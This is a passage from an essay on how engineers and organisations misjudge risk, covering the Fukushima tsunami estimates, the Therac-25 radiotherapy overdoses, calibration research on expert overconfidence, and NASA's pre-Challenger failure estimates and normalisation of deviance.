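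TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, decided that the question needed more study. TEPCO and other power companies asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake sources, and the review was unfinished in March 2011. TEPCO took no precautions in the meantime, and the regulator did not demand any. The campaign group Greenpeace, in *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* (Korean for "Lessons of Fukushima"), dates TEPCO's internal study to 2008 and writes that company officials dismissed it as "unrealistic". By Greenpeace's account, TEPCO told the regulator about a possible wave of more than 10 metres only four days before the disaster.

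On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down, the backup generators started, and the safety systems worked as designed. The ground shook harder than the design had allowed for, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking did notable damage to safety equipment. Engineers had built in generous margins against shaking but no comparable margin against floods.

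The tsunami then flooded the site to roughly the height in TEPCO's trial calculation and knocked out the on-site power supply and much of the other safety equipment. The operators lost nearly all means of controlling the three reactors that had been running, and many of the instruments for monitoring them. Those reactors overheated, their fuel melted and radioactive material escaped. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

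TEPCO could have anticipated a tsunami of this size without foreseeing a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which Japanese scientists had not thought credible in that area. The trial calculation had produced a similar wave from an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, which releases less than a tenth as much energy. TEPCO needed only to allow for a large earthquake directly offshore, which the standard method had ruled out.

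It was reasonable for TEPCO to study the 15-metre figure before acting on it, since it came from a trial with a disputed model and companies cannot rebuild a plant after every alarming calculation. But that did not justify carrying on as if the lower estimate were right until the study was finished. The IAEA points out that key equipment stood neither in watertight rooms nor on higher ground. TEPCO could have started waterproofing rooms or moving equipment higher at selected points before the experts agreed. Floods had also reached reactor sites in France in 1999 and India in 2004, and in 2007 a broken fire-fighting pipe flooded a reactor building at another TEPCO plant. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission on the accident, concluded that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

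The plant also had probabilistic safety assessments, which combine fault trees to estimate overall risk. The IAEA found that these assessments did not address flooding inside the buildings and made optimistic assumptions about how well operators would manage an accident.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

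The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, the patient could receive an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically prevent unsafe operation) to guard against this. The manufacturer, AECL, did not keep all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead.

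In 1983 AECL analysed the new machine with a fault tree. The analysts reasoned that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They noted that software does not wear out, and assumed that the computer would go wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electrical noise. Leveson and Turner found that the tree gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, which AECL did not justify. Even if that was a fair estimate for random hardware faults, it did not include the chance that a programming error would make the computer select the wrong energy.

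The analysts had reason to be confident because much of the software came from the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which had run for years without detectable errors, as Computing Cases explains in *System Safety*. After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20 contained one of the same faults. On the Therac-20, the fault had only blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers, because independent hardware cut off the beam. The good record had depended on both the software and the interlocks, but AECL kept the software for the Therac-25 and removed interlocks.

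That fault caused two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In the first case, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. She did this within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software missed the change. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the machine was not set up to give it. The patient received roughly a hundred times the planned dose in a small area. Three weeks later, the same sequence caused the second overdose. Testers had not noticed the fault because it depended on how fast the operator typed.

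A separate error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the software used a counter to show that it still had to check the turntable's position. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software treated zero as "no check needed". If the operator pressed the button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Nothing broke in either accident, and the computer executed its instructions correctly.

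AECL had warnings before the deaths in Texas in 1986. After the first overdose, at a hospital in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers told him it could not. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the system and announced that its analysis showed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, though it admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. Later that year Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent check on the turntable's position.

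The claimed improvement meant little, because either the switch or the software could cause an overdose on its own. Suppose each caused one overdose in 20,000 hours of use. Making the switch 100,000 times safer would then cut the total by about half. If the switch had never caused an overdose, which is quite possible, the change would make no difference to patients.

AECL commissioned a new safety analysis after the accidents. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that the analysts assigned a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one in 10,000 hours, to every kind of software failure, and justified it by the machine's past performance. If the earlier figure was also a rate per hour, the new one was ten million times higher. A rough check suggests that the new rate was of the right order of magnitude. Leveson and Turner count eleven machines in service, and if each ran for 2,000 hours a year over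 four years, the six overdoses came to about one in 15,000 hours.

A single rate for every software failure is still hard to defend, just as a single rate for every possible car failure would be. AECL acknowledged in its final report that many of the results depended on the rate the analysts chose. The analysts' more useful change was to stop assuming that one part of the program would catch another part's mistakes, and to count any combination of software faults as a single event.

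AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no way for the functions that scanned the electron beam and selected its energy to operate incorrectly, but the code was too complex and the time too short for the inspection to justify high confidence. AECL therefore decided to fit interlocks that did not depend on the computer, which it could do without knowing the software's true failure rate.

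In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson writes that many engineers still have great confidence in software, and that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

### Why a more precise calculation would not have helped

Suppose the real outcome is f(x, z), where x is everything in the model and z is whatever the modellers left out. The modellers calculate f(x, 0). Better data on x and more careful arithmetic bring their result closer to f(x, 0), but the gap between f(x, 0) and f(x, z) stays the same.

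With better measurements of everything except lithium-7, Bravo's designers might have narrowed their range from 4–8 megatons to 5.9–6.1, which would have made them more confident but no less wrong. TEPCO did refine its model for Fukushima. Greenpeace gives 5.7 metres as the height that the plant could withstand before the accident, and TEPCO's better seabed and tidal data produced an estimate of 6.1. That 40-centimetre change was small compared with the change of about 9 metres that came from allowing for an earthquake in the missing part of the trench. AECL's work on the switch after the Hamilton accident also refined the old model, without fixing the faults in the software.

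Uncertainty ranges have the same weakness. A thousand simulations of the waves at Fukushima, each with a slightly different tide, would all have used the same incomplete list of earthquakes.

The three omissions called for different remedies. Bravo's designers had left out a physical process that a laboratory measurement could have revealed. TEPCO had assumed the wrong range of environmental conditions, and the local historical record was too short to correct this, so it needed evidence from similar coasts and from the geology of the trench. The Therac-25's analysts knew that the machine had a computer, but their assumptions excluded errors in its program. To find the faults, someone had to examine the code and use the machine as real operators did, including typing quickly and correcting their entries.

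A safety margin would have helped more than precision in two of the cases. Planning for two and a half times the expected yield would have covered Bravo, and flood protection at two and a half times TEPCO's 6.1 metres would have been about 15 metres high. Margins that large are expensive, but engineers sometimes build them. No ordinary margin could have corrected the Therac-25's figure of 10⁻¹¹, because it described random hardware faults, whereas programming errors injured the patients.

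These cases cannot show how often omissions cause accidents, because every model leaves out nearly everything, usually with good reason, and nobody investigates the omissions that do no harm. But in all three cases, someone considered the danger. Mark suspected that Bravo might exceed its forecast, although his figure stayed within the official range. TEPCO had calculated a 15-metre wave, and sent the question for review to the society whose method had excluded such a wave. The physicist in Georgia asked AECL about almost exactly the failure that occurred, and its engineers assured him that the machine could not fail that way.

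## How sure experts are and how often they are right

AECL's engineers were sure that the Therac-25 could not deliver an unspread electron beam, and they were wrong. One case cannot show whether engineers are usually overconfident, because even someone who is right 99 times in 100 is sometimes wrong. Psychologists have therefore collected thousands of confident answers and counted how many were correct.

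### Measuring overconfidence

A person is well calibrated if about 90% of the statements they make with 90% confidence are true. Overconfidence is the amount by which stated confidence exceeds the share of statements that are true, so someone who is 90% confident and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982), a review of research up to 1980, starts from the view that a probability expresses a degree of belief. On that view, no single probability is correct or incorrect, and researchers can only check a large set of them against what happened.

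*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) that compared people's confidence with their accuracy. Sixty-six people saw pairs of causes of death, chose the one that kills more Americans, and stated the odds that they were right. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 75% confidence, and odds of 100 to 1 to 99%. Another 42 people answered general-knowledge questions in the same way.

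| Stated odds | Share that should be correct | Correct, causes of death | Correct, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 66% | 74% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 80% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 94% |

People judged their own accuracy well when they gave low odds. But they gave odds of a million to one 157 times in the first experiment, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. A few very confident people could have given most of these answers, though overconfidence was more widespread. Thirty percent of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, which is false. A 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration helped a little. The 40 people who heard it before they started were right on 83% of the answers to which they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more.

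The researchers also tested whether people believed the odds they gave. They offered a game in which participants paid a dollar for every wrong answer given at 50 to 1 or better, and won a dollar whenever the experimenter drew a red chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The game favours anyone whose odds are accurate. Most participants were eager to play, and they lost so much that the researchers gave the money back.

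Engineers estimate quantities, such as failure rates, more often than they choose between two answers. To test how well people judge their own estimates, researchers ask them for a low and a high value that they are 98% sure the truth lies between. If their confidence were accurate, the truth would fall outside the range 2% of the time. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with many kinds of people it fell outside 20–50% of the time.

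Experts don't necessarily do better when they have to go beyond their data. In 1976 two researchers asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, there would have been only a 1 in 128 chance of all seven missing. But they all judged the same embankment, so the result is closer to one test than to seven, because one shared mistake about the clay could explain every miss.

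The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 set ranges the same way when it estimated the chance of a core melt. Three years later, a review committee was certain that these ranges were too narrow but could not say by how much.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish a standard error with each measurement. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the true value should lie within two standard errors of the measurement about 95% of the time. Later, more precise measurements show whether it did. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measurements of constants such as the speed of light and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. The difficulty is estimating systematic errors. A badly adjusted instrument shifts every reading in the same direction, so repeating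 the measurement does not reveal the fault, and the physicist has to judge how large the shift might be.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, extended the comparison to several hundred series of measurements in nuclear and particle physics. In his example of the neutron's lifetime, successive measurements came closer to the modern value, but the errors did not shrink relative to the uncertainty that the physicists stated, so the physicists had not become better at judging their own accuracy.

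### The car that would not start

Those studies tested people on questions they were given. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice omissions. In it, 93 college students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. The instructions warned that the listed categories probably did not cover everything. Anyone who noticed the gap would have moved all the missing failures to "all other problems".

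| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" needed on the short tree | "Other" given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students raised their estimates, but by only 16% of the required amount on one short tree and 28% on the other. They credited most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics made 41% of the required change where students made 16%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The required amounts also come from the groups who saw the full tree,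 not from records of real breakdowns.

People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. In a second study, people who saw a short tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which problems count as "other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust would be reasonable in everyday life, but it is dangerous in an official reviewing a company's safety case, because the official's job is to check whether it is justified.

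A reviewer who finds nothing missing from a list of hazards has therefore learned little about whether it is complete. In the car experiment, the removed branches accounted for roughly half of all failures, so restoring them would about double the total. The error can be much larger in a safety analysis, because designers add safeguards that make the listed hazards less likely, while an unlisted hazard, like the burst pipe in the invented plant, gets no safeguard.

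Reviewers can partly protect themselves by writing their own list before they read the company's. Slovic and colleagues also describe kinds of hazard that experts tend to overlook. One is the effect of a failure on the rest of the machine. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Another is how people respond to protection. Dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, so the average yearly loss can rise even though floods become rarer.

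### Shlyakhter's correction

If experts in a field have understated their errors, analysts can use that record to correct new estimates. Shlyakhter took the difference between each old estimate and the later, better value, and divided it by the uncertainty the experts had stated to get a ratio, t. If errors followed a normal distribution, t would exceed 3 in only 0.3% of cases. Deviations that large were much more common, and he found that a distribution with an exponential tail described them better. In its simplest form, the chance of a deviation larger than t is exp(−t), which gives 5% for t = 3.

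His full version explains where such a tail could come from. He assumed that the true standard error is always at least as large as the stated one, by a factor that varies from case to case. If the factor is always 1, the errors follow the normal curve. The more it varies, the commoner large surprises become. Shlyakhter fitted the amount of variation to physical measurements, to United Nations population forecasts made in 1972 for 1985, and to American energy forecasts for 1990. His curves give roughly the following chances:

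| Curve | Off by more than 3 stated standard errors | Off by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Simple exponential, exp(−t) | 5% | 0.7% |
| Fitted to physical measurements | 10% | 2% |
| Fitted to population and energy forecasts | 33% | 15% |

After many apparent discoveries failed to hold up, particle physicists adopted the rule that they call a result a discovery only if it differs by at least five standard errors from what they would expect without a new effect.

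The difference matters most for very small probabilities. A deviation of more than six standard errors has a chance of about two in a billion under the normal curve, but about 1 in 400 under exp(−t). An engineer who calls a failure "extremely improbable" because some load would have to be six standard errors above its expected value relies on the tail of the normal curve, where past errors support it least.

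The designers of Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, and got 15. If the 2 megatons are treated as one standard error, as in Shlyakhter's method, the result was 4.5 standard errors above the forecast. The chance of an error that large is about 1 in 150,000 under the normal curve, but nearly 1 in 5 under his curve for forecasts. Making that correction would not have required knowing about lithium-7, because the record of earlier forecasts already includes the effects of what other people overlooked.

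In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), Shlyakhter recommends that analysts widen their stated ranges by a standard factor based on past errors in their field. According to his fitted curves, a 95% range should be about twice as wide for physical measurements and four times as wide for population and energy forecasts.

Even these curves may understate the experts' overconfidence. Shlyakhter left out 31 of 164 countries because of extreme errors, caused for instance by unexpected migration. He also dropped about a quarter of the energy forecasts, which had missed by more than a hundred times their stated uncertainty, reasoning that uncertain inputs could not explain misses that large. That is sensible in a study of uncertain inputs, but safety engineers need to know about those misses. On the other hand, the energy forecasters had published low and high scenarios without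 saying how likely the truth was to fall between them. Shlyakhter assumed 68%, so part of their apparent overconfidence depends on that assumption.

His statistical tests supported the exponential shape for physical measurements only up to four standard errors. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ would require extending it to about 21. The correction is useful for widening ordinary error bars, but it can't be used to calculate the true probability of an event claimed to have a one in a billion chance.

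### Where overconfidence is smaller

Some people are well calibrated. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, forecasters at the US National Weather Service, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. People tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on very easy ones.

Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) argue that researchers can make overconfidence appear, disappear or reverse by changing the conditions of the test, such as the choice of questions. How easily examples come to mind is often a fair guide to how common something is, but it misleads people about how common homicide and suicide are. If a researcher picks many questions where this guide misleads, even a person with sensible habits will look overconfident.

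This is a serious objection to reading the 90% in the table as a fact about human judgement in general. It is weaker against the evidence from physics, because nobody chose the speed of light as a trick question, and physicists published their error bars on their own initiative. The objection also does little to reassure us about rare accidents, which often happen where a normally reliable rule fails.

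The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to use these differences between experts. Analysts ask each expert the questions that matter, along with test questions whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest. An expert with exactly that pattern gets a calibration score of 1. An expert with four true values below the lowest figure and four above the highest scores about 0.006. The method also rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't score well by giving very wide ones, and then gives more weight to the experts who score well.

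Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions instead of their reputation, which is a clear improvement. But it works only if skill on those questions carries over to the real one. That is plausible when both concern valve failure rates, but much less plausible when the real question is whether anyone has overlooked a way for the plant to fail.

### When confidence deserves trust

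Weather forecasters state a probability every day and learn the next day whether it rained. After a hundred forecasts of "30%", they can check whether it rained on about thirty of those days, and adjust if it didn't. Confidence deserves trust when it is backed by a record like this, with explicit probabilities, many similar cases, and quick, unambiguous outcomes.

Rare disasters give experts almost no feedback on their estimates. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the true figure is ten times higher. There is still a 96% chance that a plant will run for forty years without such an accident, so the analyst will very probably have the same clean record as a colleague whose estimate was right. Even when the outcome is known quickly, a single case is rarely enough to judge an expert's estimate. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in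 Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey that asked experts how likely H5N1 bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. It did not, but that is only weak evidence that an expert who said 5% judged the risk better than one who said 40%.

Engineers can sometimes use the record of similar projects in place of personal experience. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 after engineers filled its reservoir, certain that they had solved the dam's many construction problems. The 1 in 300 rate was a far better starting point than certainty, although it could not have been used to identify what was wrong with Teton. A dam with many known problems deserved a higher estimate.

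Safety engineers get good feedback about pumps, valves and test results, so their confidence about those can be well founded. They get very little feedback about whether their lists of hazards were complete. A company could gather this feedback by keeping every finished analysis and recording any unlisted hazard later discovered in service. After a few dozen analyses, it could compare its measured rate of omissions with its engineers' confidence.

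## How organisations come to understate risk

NASA had seen damage to the part of the Space Shuttle that later destroyed Challenger. It recovered the two solid rocket boosters from the sea after launch, and on several flights engineers found that hot gas had scorched the rubber rings sealing the joints. NASA kept flying the Shuttle, and on its 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, a seal in the right-hand booster failed. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

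Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Individual overconfidence is a poor explanation for a thousandfold gap between two groups in the same agency.

### A number that began as a word

The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. He made the point in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident.

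The record of earlier rockets was very different. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because that count included early flights, which expose design errors, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, NASA might get slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, even 1 in 100 per booster meant 1 in 50 per flight, before counting other possible failures, so the engineers' estimate was not pessimistic.

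The managers' figure came from studies that NASA had to make because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes them. In the first, the J. H. Wiggins Company noted that other solid rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract set this record aside because it included old motors, and "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In a second study, done for the Air Force in 1983, analysts at Teledyne Energy Systems criticised the first for disregarding its own data, apparently at the sponsor's direction. They used the boosters' track record instead and estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

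NASA's Johnson Space Center then made its own study, published in 1985. Its analysts assigned a likelihood level to each possible failure listed on a set of worksheets. They rated a fracture in a booster's casing or joints as "remote", which a separate table defined as 1 in 100,000. They had not counted or calculated anything to reach that figure. According to *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), the highest level on the scale was "frequent", which meant 1 in 100. Solid rockets had actually failed more often than that, so the scale had no level for their real failure rate.

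Managers gave Feynman the same figure, 1 in 100,000, for the Shuttle's main engines, but their engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. If the engines and the booster joints each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the risk for the whole Shuttle had to be at least twice that, so the managers' figures were inconsistent.

Five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He said the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". Silveira was presenting a goal as a measurement. Feynman found the same confusion in a 1985 NASA document, which stated that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

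NASA had some reason to distrust numerical risk analysis. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated a less than 5% chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back. NASA's head feared that the number could do irreparable harm if it became public, and he ended the work. Apollo then landed six crews and brought them all home, which made the calculation look foolish. But NASA drew too broad a conclusion from this and stopped collecting the data that a better analysis would have needed, such as the running times of components. It could then say truthfully that it had no statistics, but it could still have counted how often solid rockets blow up, which needs no elaborate model.

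NASA had to win support for the Shuttle from a sceptical Congress and White House, which it had not had to do for Apollo. It presented the Shuttle as something like an airliner. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director, told IEEE Spectrum that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" and judged the risk by what others would accept.

### What one accident should do to an estimate

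Before the first flight, an outsider might have considered only the managers' and engineers' figures, and trusted the managers' by 99 to 1. Even this person should have planned on a risk of about 1 in 9,000, because of the 1% chance that the engineers were right.

Challenger was the first loss, and it came after 24 safe flights. The probability of exactly that sequence is

- 0.99²⁴ × 0.01 = 0.00786 if the engineers were right;
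- 0.99999²⁴ × 0.00001 = 0.00001 if the managers were right.

The sequence is about 790 times more likely if the engineers' figure is right. If the odds that they were right started at 1 to 99, multiplying by 790 raises them to about 8 to 1.

| | Managers: 1 in 100,000 | Engineers: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's confidence before the first flight | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of 24 safe flights | 99.98% | 79% |
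| Confidence after 24 safe flights | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a loss on the next flight | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Confidence after the loss | 11% | 89% |

The 24 successful flights barely changed the outsider's mind, and shouldn't have, because they were likely on either figure. Someone would have had to start out almost 99.9% sure of the managers' figure to still give it an even chance of being right after the accident. The result depends on which figure is taken as the managers'. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of Shuttle operations in the 1990s, gave the pre-Challenger estimate as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. With that estimate and the same starting odds of 99 to 1, the loss would raise the probability that the engineers were right to only 44%.

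The accident was strong evidence against the managers' figure, but it did not show that the engineers' figure was right. A first loss on the 25th flight is almost exactly as likely if the risk is 1 in 10 as if it is 1 in 100.

The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones counts 133 successful missions and two losses, the second being Columbia in 2003. That is a loss rate of 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

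NASA later estimated how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the resulting risk of loss for the first flight was 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reproduces a newspaper account with slightly different numbers: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. If those early figures are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss. It may have been lucky, or the model may exaggerate the early danger because its makers knew what had gone wrong.

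Benjamin and colleagues also tried to separate what NASA could have known from what it couldn't. They removed from the model what the two accidents had revealed, and found that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at about 1 in 50, when the real risk was around 1 in 10. The managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than 1 in 50. By this rough estimate, unrecognised dangers account for a factor of five, and the agency's failure to use what its own people knew accounts for the remaining factor of 2,000.

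Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA did not deal with the main dangers until an accident had exposed them. Sometimes the risk rose. To comply with a directive against Freon, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the external fuel tank, and more pieces then broke off and struck the Shuttle. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this raised the total risk by about 80%. Foam striking the wing later destroyed Columbia. By then NASA had returned to numerical risk analysis, but a limited study in 1998 put the risk at only 1 in 234.

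### How damage turned into a safety margin

At reviews before each flight, NASA officials had evidence of damage to the seals and had to decide whether the seals were good enough. They did not use the figure of 1 in 100,000 to decide whether to launch Challenger.

Each joint in a booster had two rubber O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and about 37 feet around. The designers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected ignition pressure to squeeze the rings tight, but the joint opened slightly, and the rubber had to spring back into the gap within a fraction of a second. Feynman (1987) said in a lecture that when Thiokol asked the rubber's manufacturer for advice, the manufacturer replied that O-rings were not meant for such use. Cold makes rubber stiff, and by Feynman's account it was 29°F when Challenger flew, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

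On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten into a ring to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials concluded they had "a safety factor of three". Engineers use "safety factor" to mean extra strength held in reserve against unexpected loads and hidden flaws. Feynman compared the seal to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Nobody would say such a bridge had strength to spare. The designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant they did not understand the joint.

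Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion. Its makers had fitted a curve to data on a similar material, but some data points lay at twice the curve and others at half. Real erosion could therefore easily be double the prediction, which would use up most of a safety factor of three. The makers also had to assume a strength for the jet of gas, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. In his lecture, Feynman described a NASA briefing page on the seals that listed the lack of a good second seal as "most critical" and, further down, stated that analysis showed it was safe to continue flying.

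Something similar happened with the main engines, whose fuel pump turbines had blades that tended to crack. Under a rule NASA had adopted from aviation, engineers could certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failing, and a crack counted as a failure. Tests found cracked blades after 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power), but NASA then set the limit for all such blades at that same time.

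Officials argued that a limit of 1,900 seconds was cautious because one turbine had run for twice that long, 3,800 seconds, without a crack. But two others that ran at least as long as that turbine had 17 cracked blades between them. The last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so under the original rule the limit should have been no more than half that, or 550 seconds. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran beyond 1,375 seconds cracked. Officials eventually stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

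Feynman conceded that inspecting for cracks and replacing damaged blades might be safe, since cracks take time to grow. Three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades and not lost a blade. But he objected that NASA did not know cracks always grew slowly enough, and that it had changed the limit each time to fit the damage.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent almost ten years studying the history of the Shuttle's booster seals. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people in an organisation come to accept as normal something they once considered a warning sign by their own standards. Engineers find damage that the design did not predict, report it, study it, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The Shuttle flies and comes back. At the next review, they ask only whether the damage is worse than last time. After enough flights,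 small increases in the accepted damage can add up to far more than anyone would have approved at the beginning.

As the update above shows, each safe return is weak evidence about the danger, but officials treated it as conclusive.

The presidential commission had offered a harsher explanation. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had objected to flying in the cold, but managers had gone ahead. To stay on schedule, the commission said, the managers had knowingly taken a risk, broken NASA's own rules and kept the dispute from their superiors. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she started from the same view because she wanted a case of misconduct for a book. In the 13th month of her research, she checked three alleged rule violations against NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed them. She concluded that the cause was "mistake,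 not misconduct".

Jones explains that a waiver in NASA's system was a formal decision based on a risk assessment, but the commission treated it as a decision to ignore a launch constraint. Vaughan does not deny that managers were under pressure, but she argues that years of tight budgets and schedules had shaped what they regarded as an ordinary risk, so they did not see themselves as gambling.

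Allinson objects that the word "mistake" hides choices that people were responsible for. NASA had picked Thiokol's booster design even though it ranked last of four for engineering, and had cut its spending on safety tests. Managers did not tell the crew about the engineers' warning. Senior officials later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the warning. Allinson finds it grotesque to argue, in defence of the people who kept quiet, that no rule required them to speak.

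He is right that following the rules doesn't excuse anyone, since people who follow rules can also see when the rules fail. But that argument is about blame, and Vaughan has better evidence about the cause. If a few reckless managers had been the problem, replacing them should have solved it. Yet after NASA had reorganised its safety work, other managers watched foam strike the Shuttle on flight after flight and came to accept that too, until it destroyed Columbia. The board that investigated the Columbia accident adopted Vaughan's explanation, but its support isn't independent because she contributed to its report.

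The dispute matters because the two sides imply different remedies. Penalties work on people who know they are breaking a rule, but Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that penalties will not deter people who have come to see the deviation as normal.

Her theory explains the seals better than it explains the figure of 1 in 100,000, which did not come from a series of small steps. A committee had the failure record of solid rockets but decided to assume a lower failure rate. Teledyne's analysts told the Air Force this three years before the accident.

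### The 737 MAX

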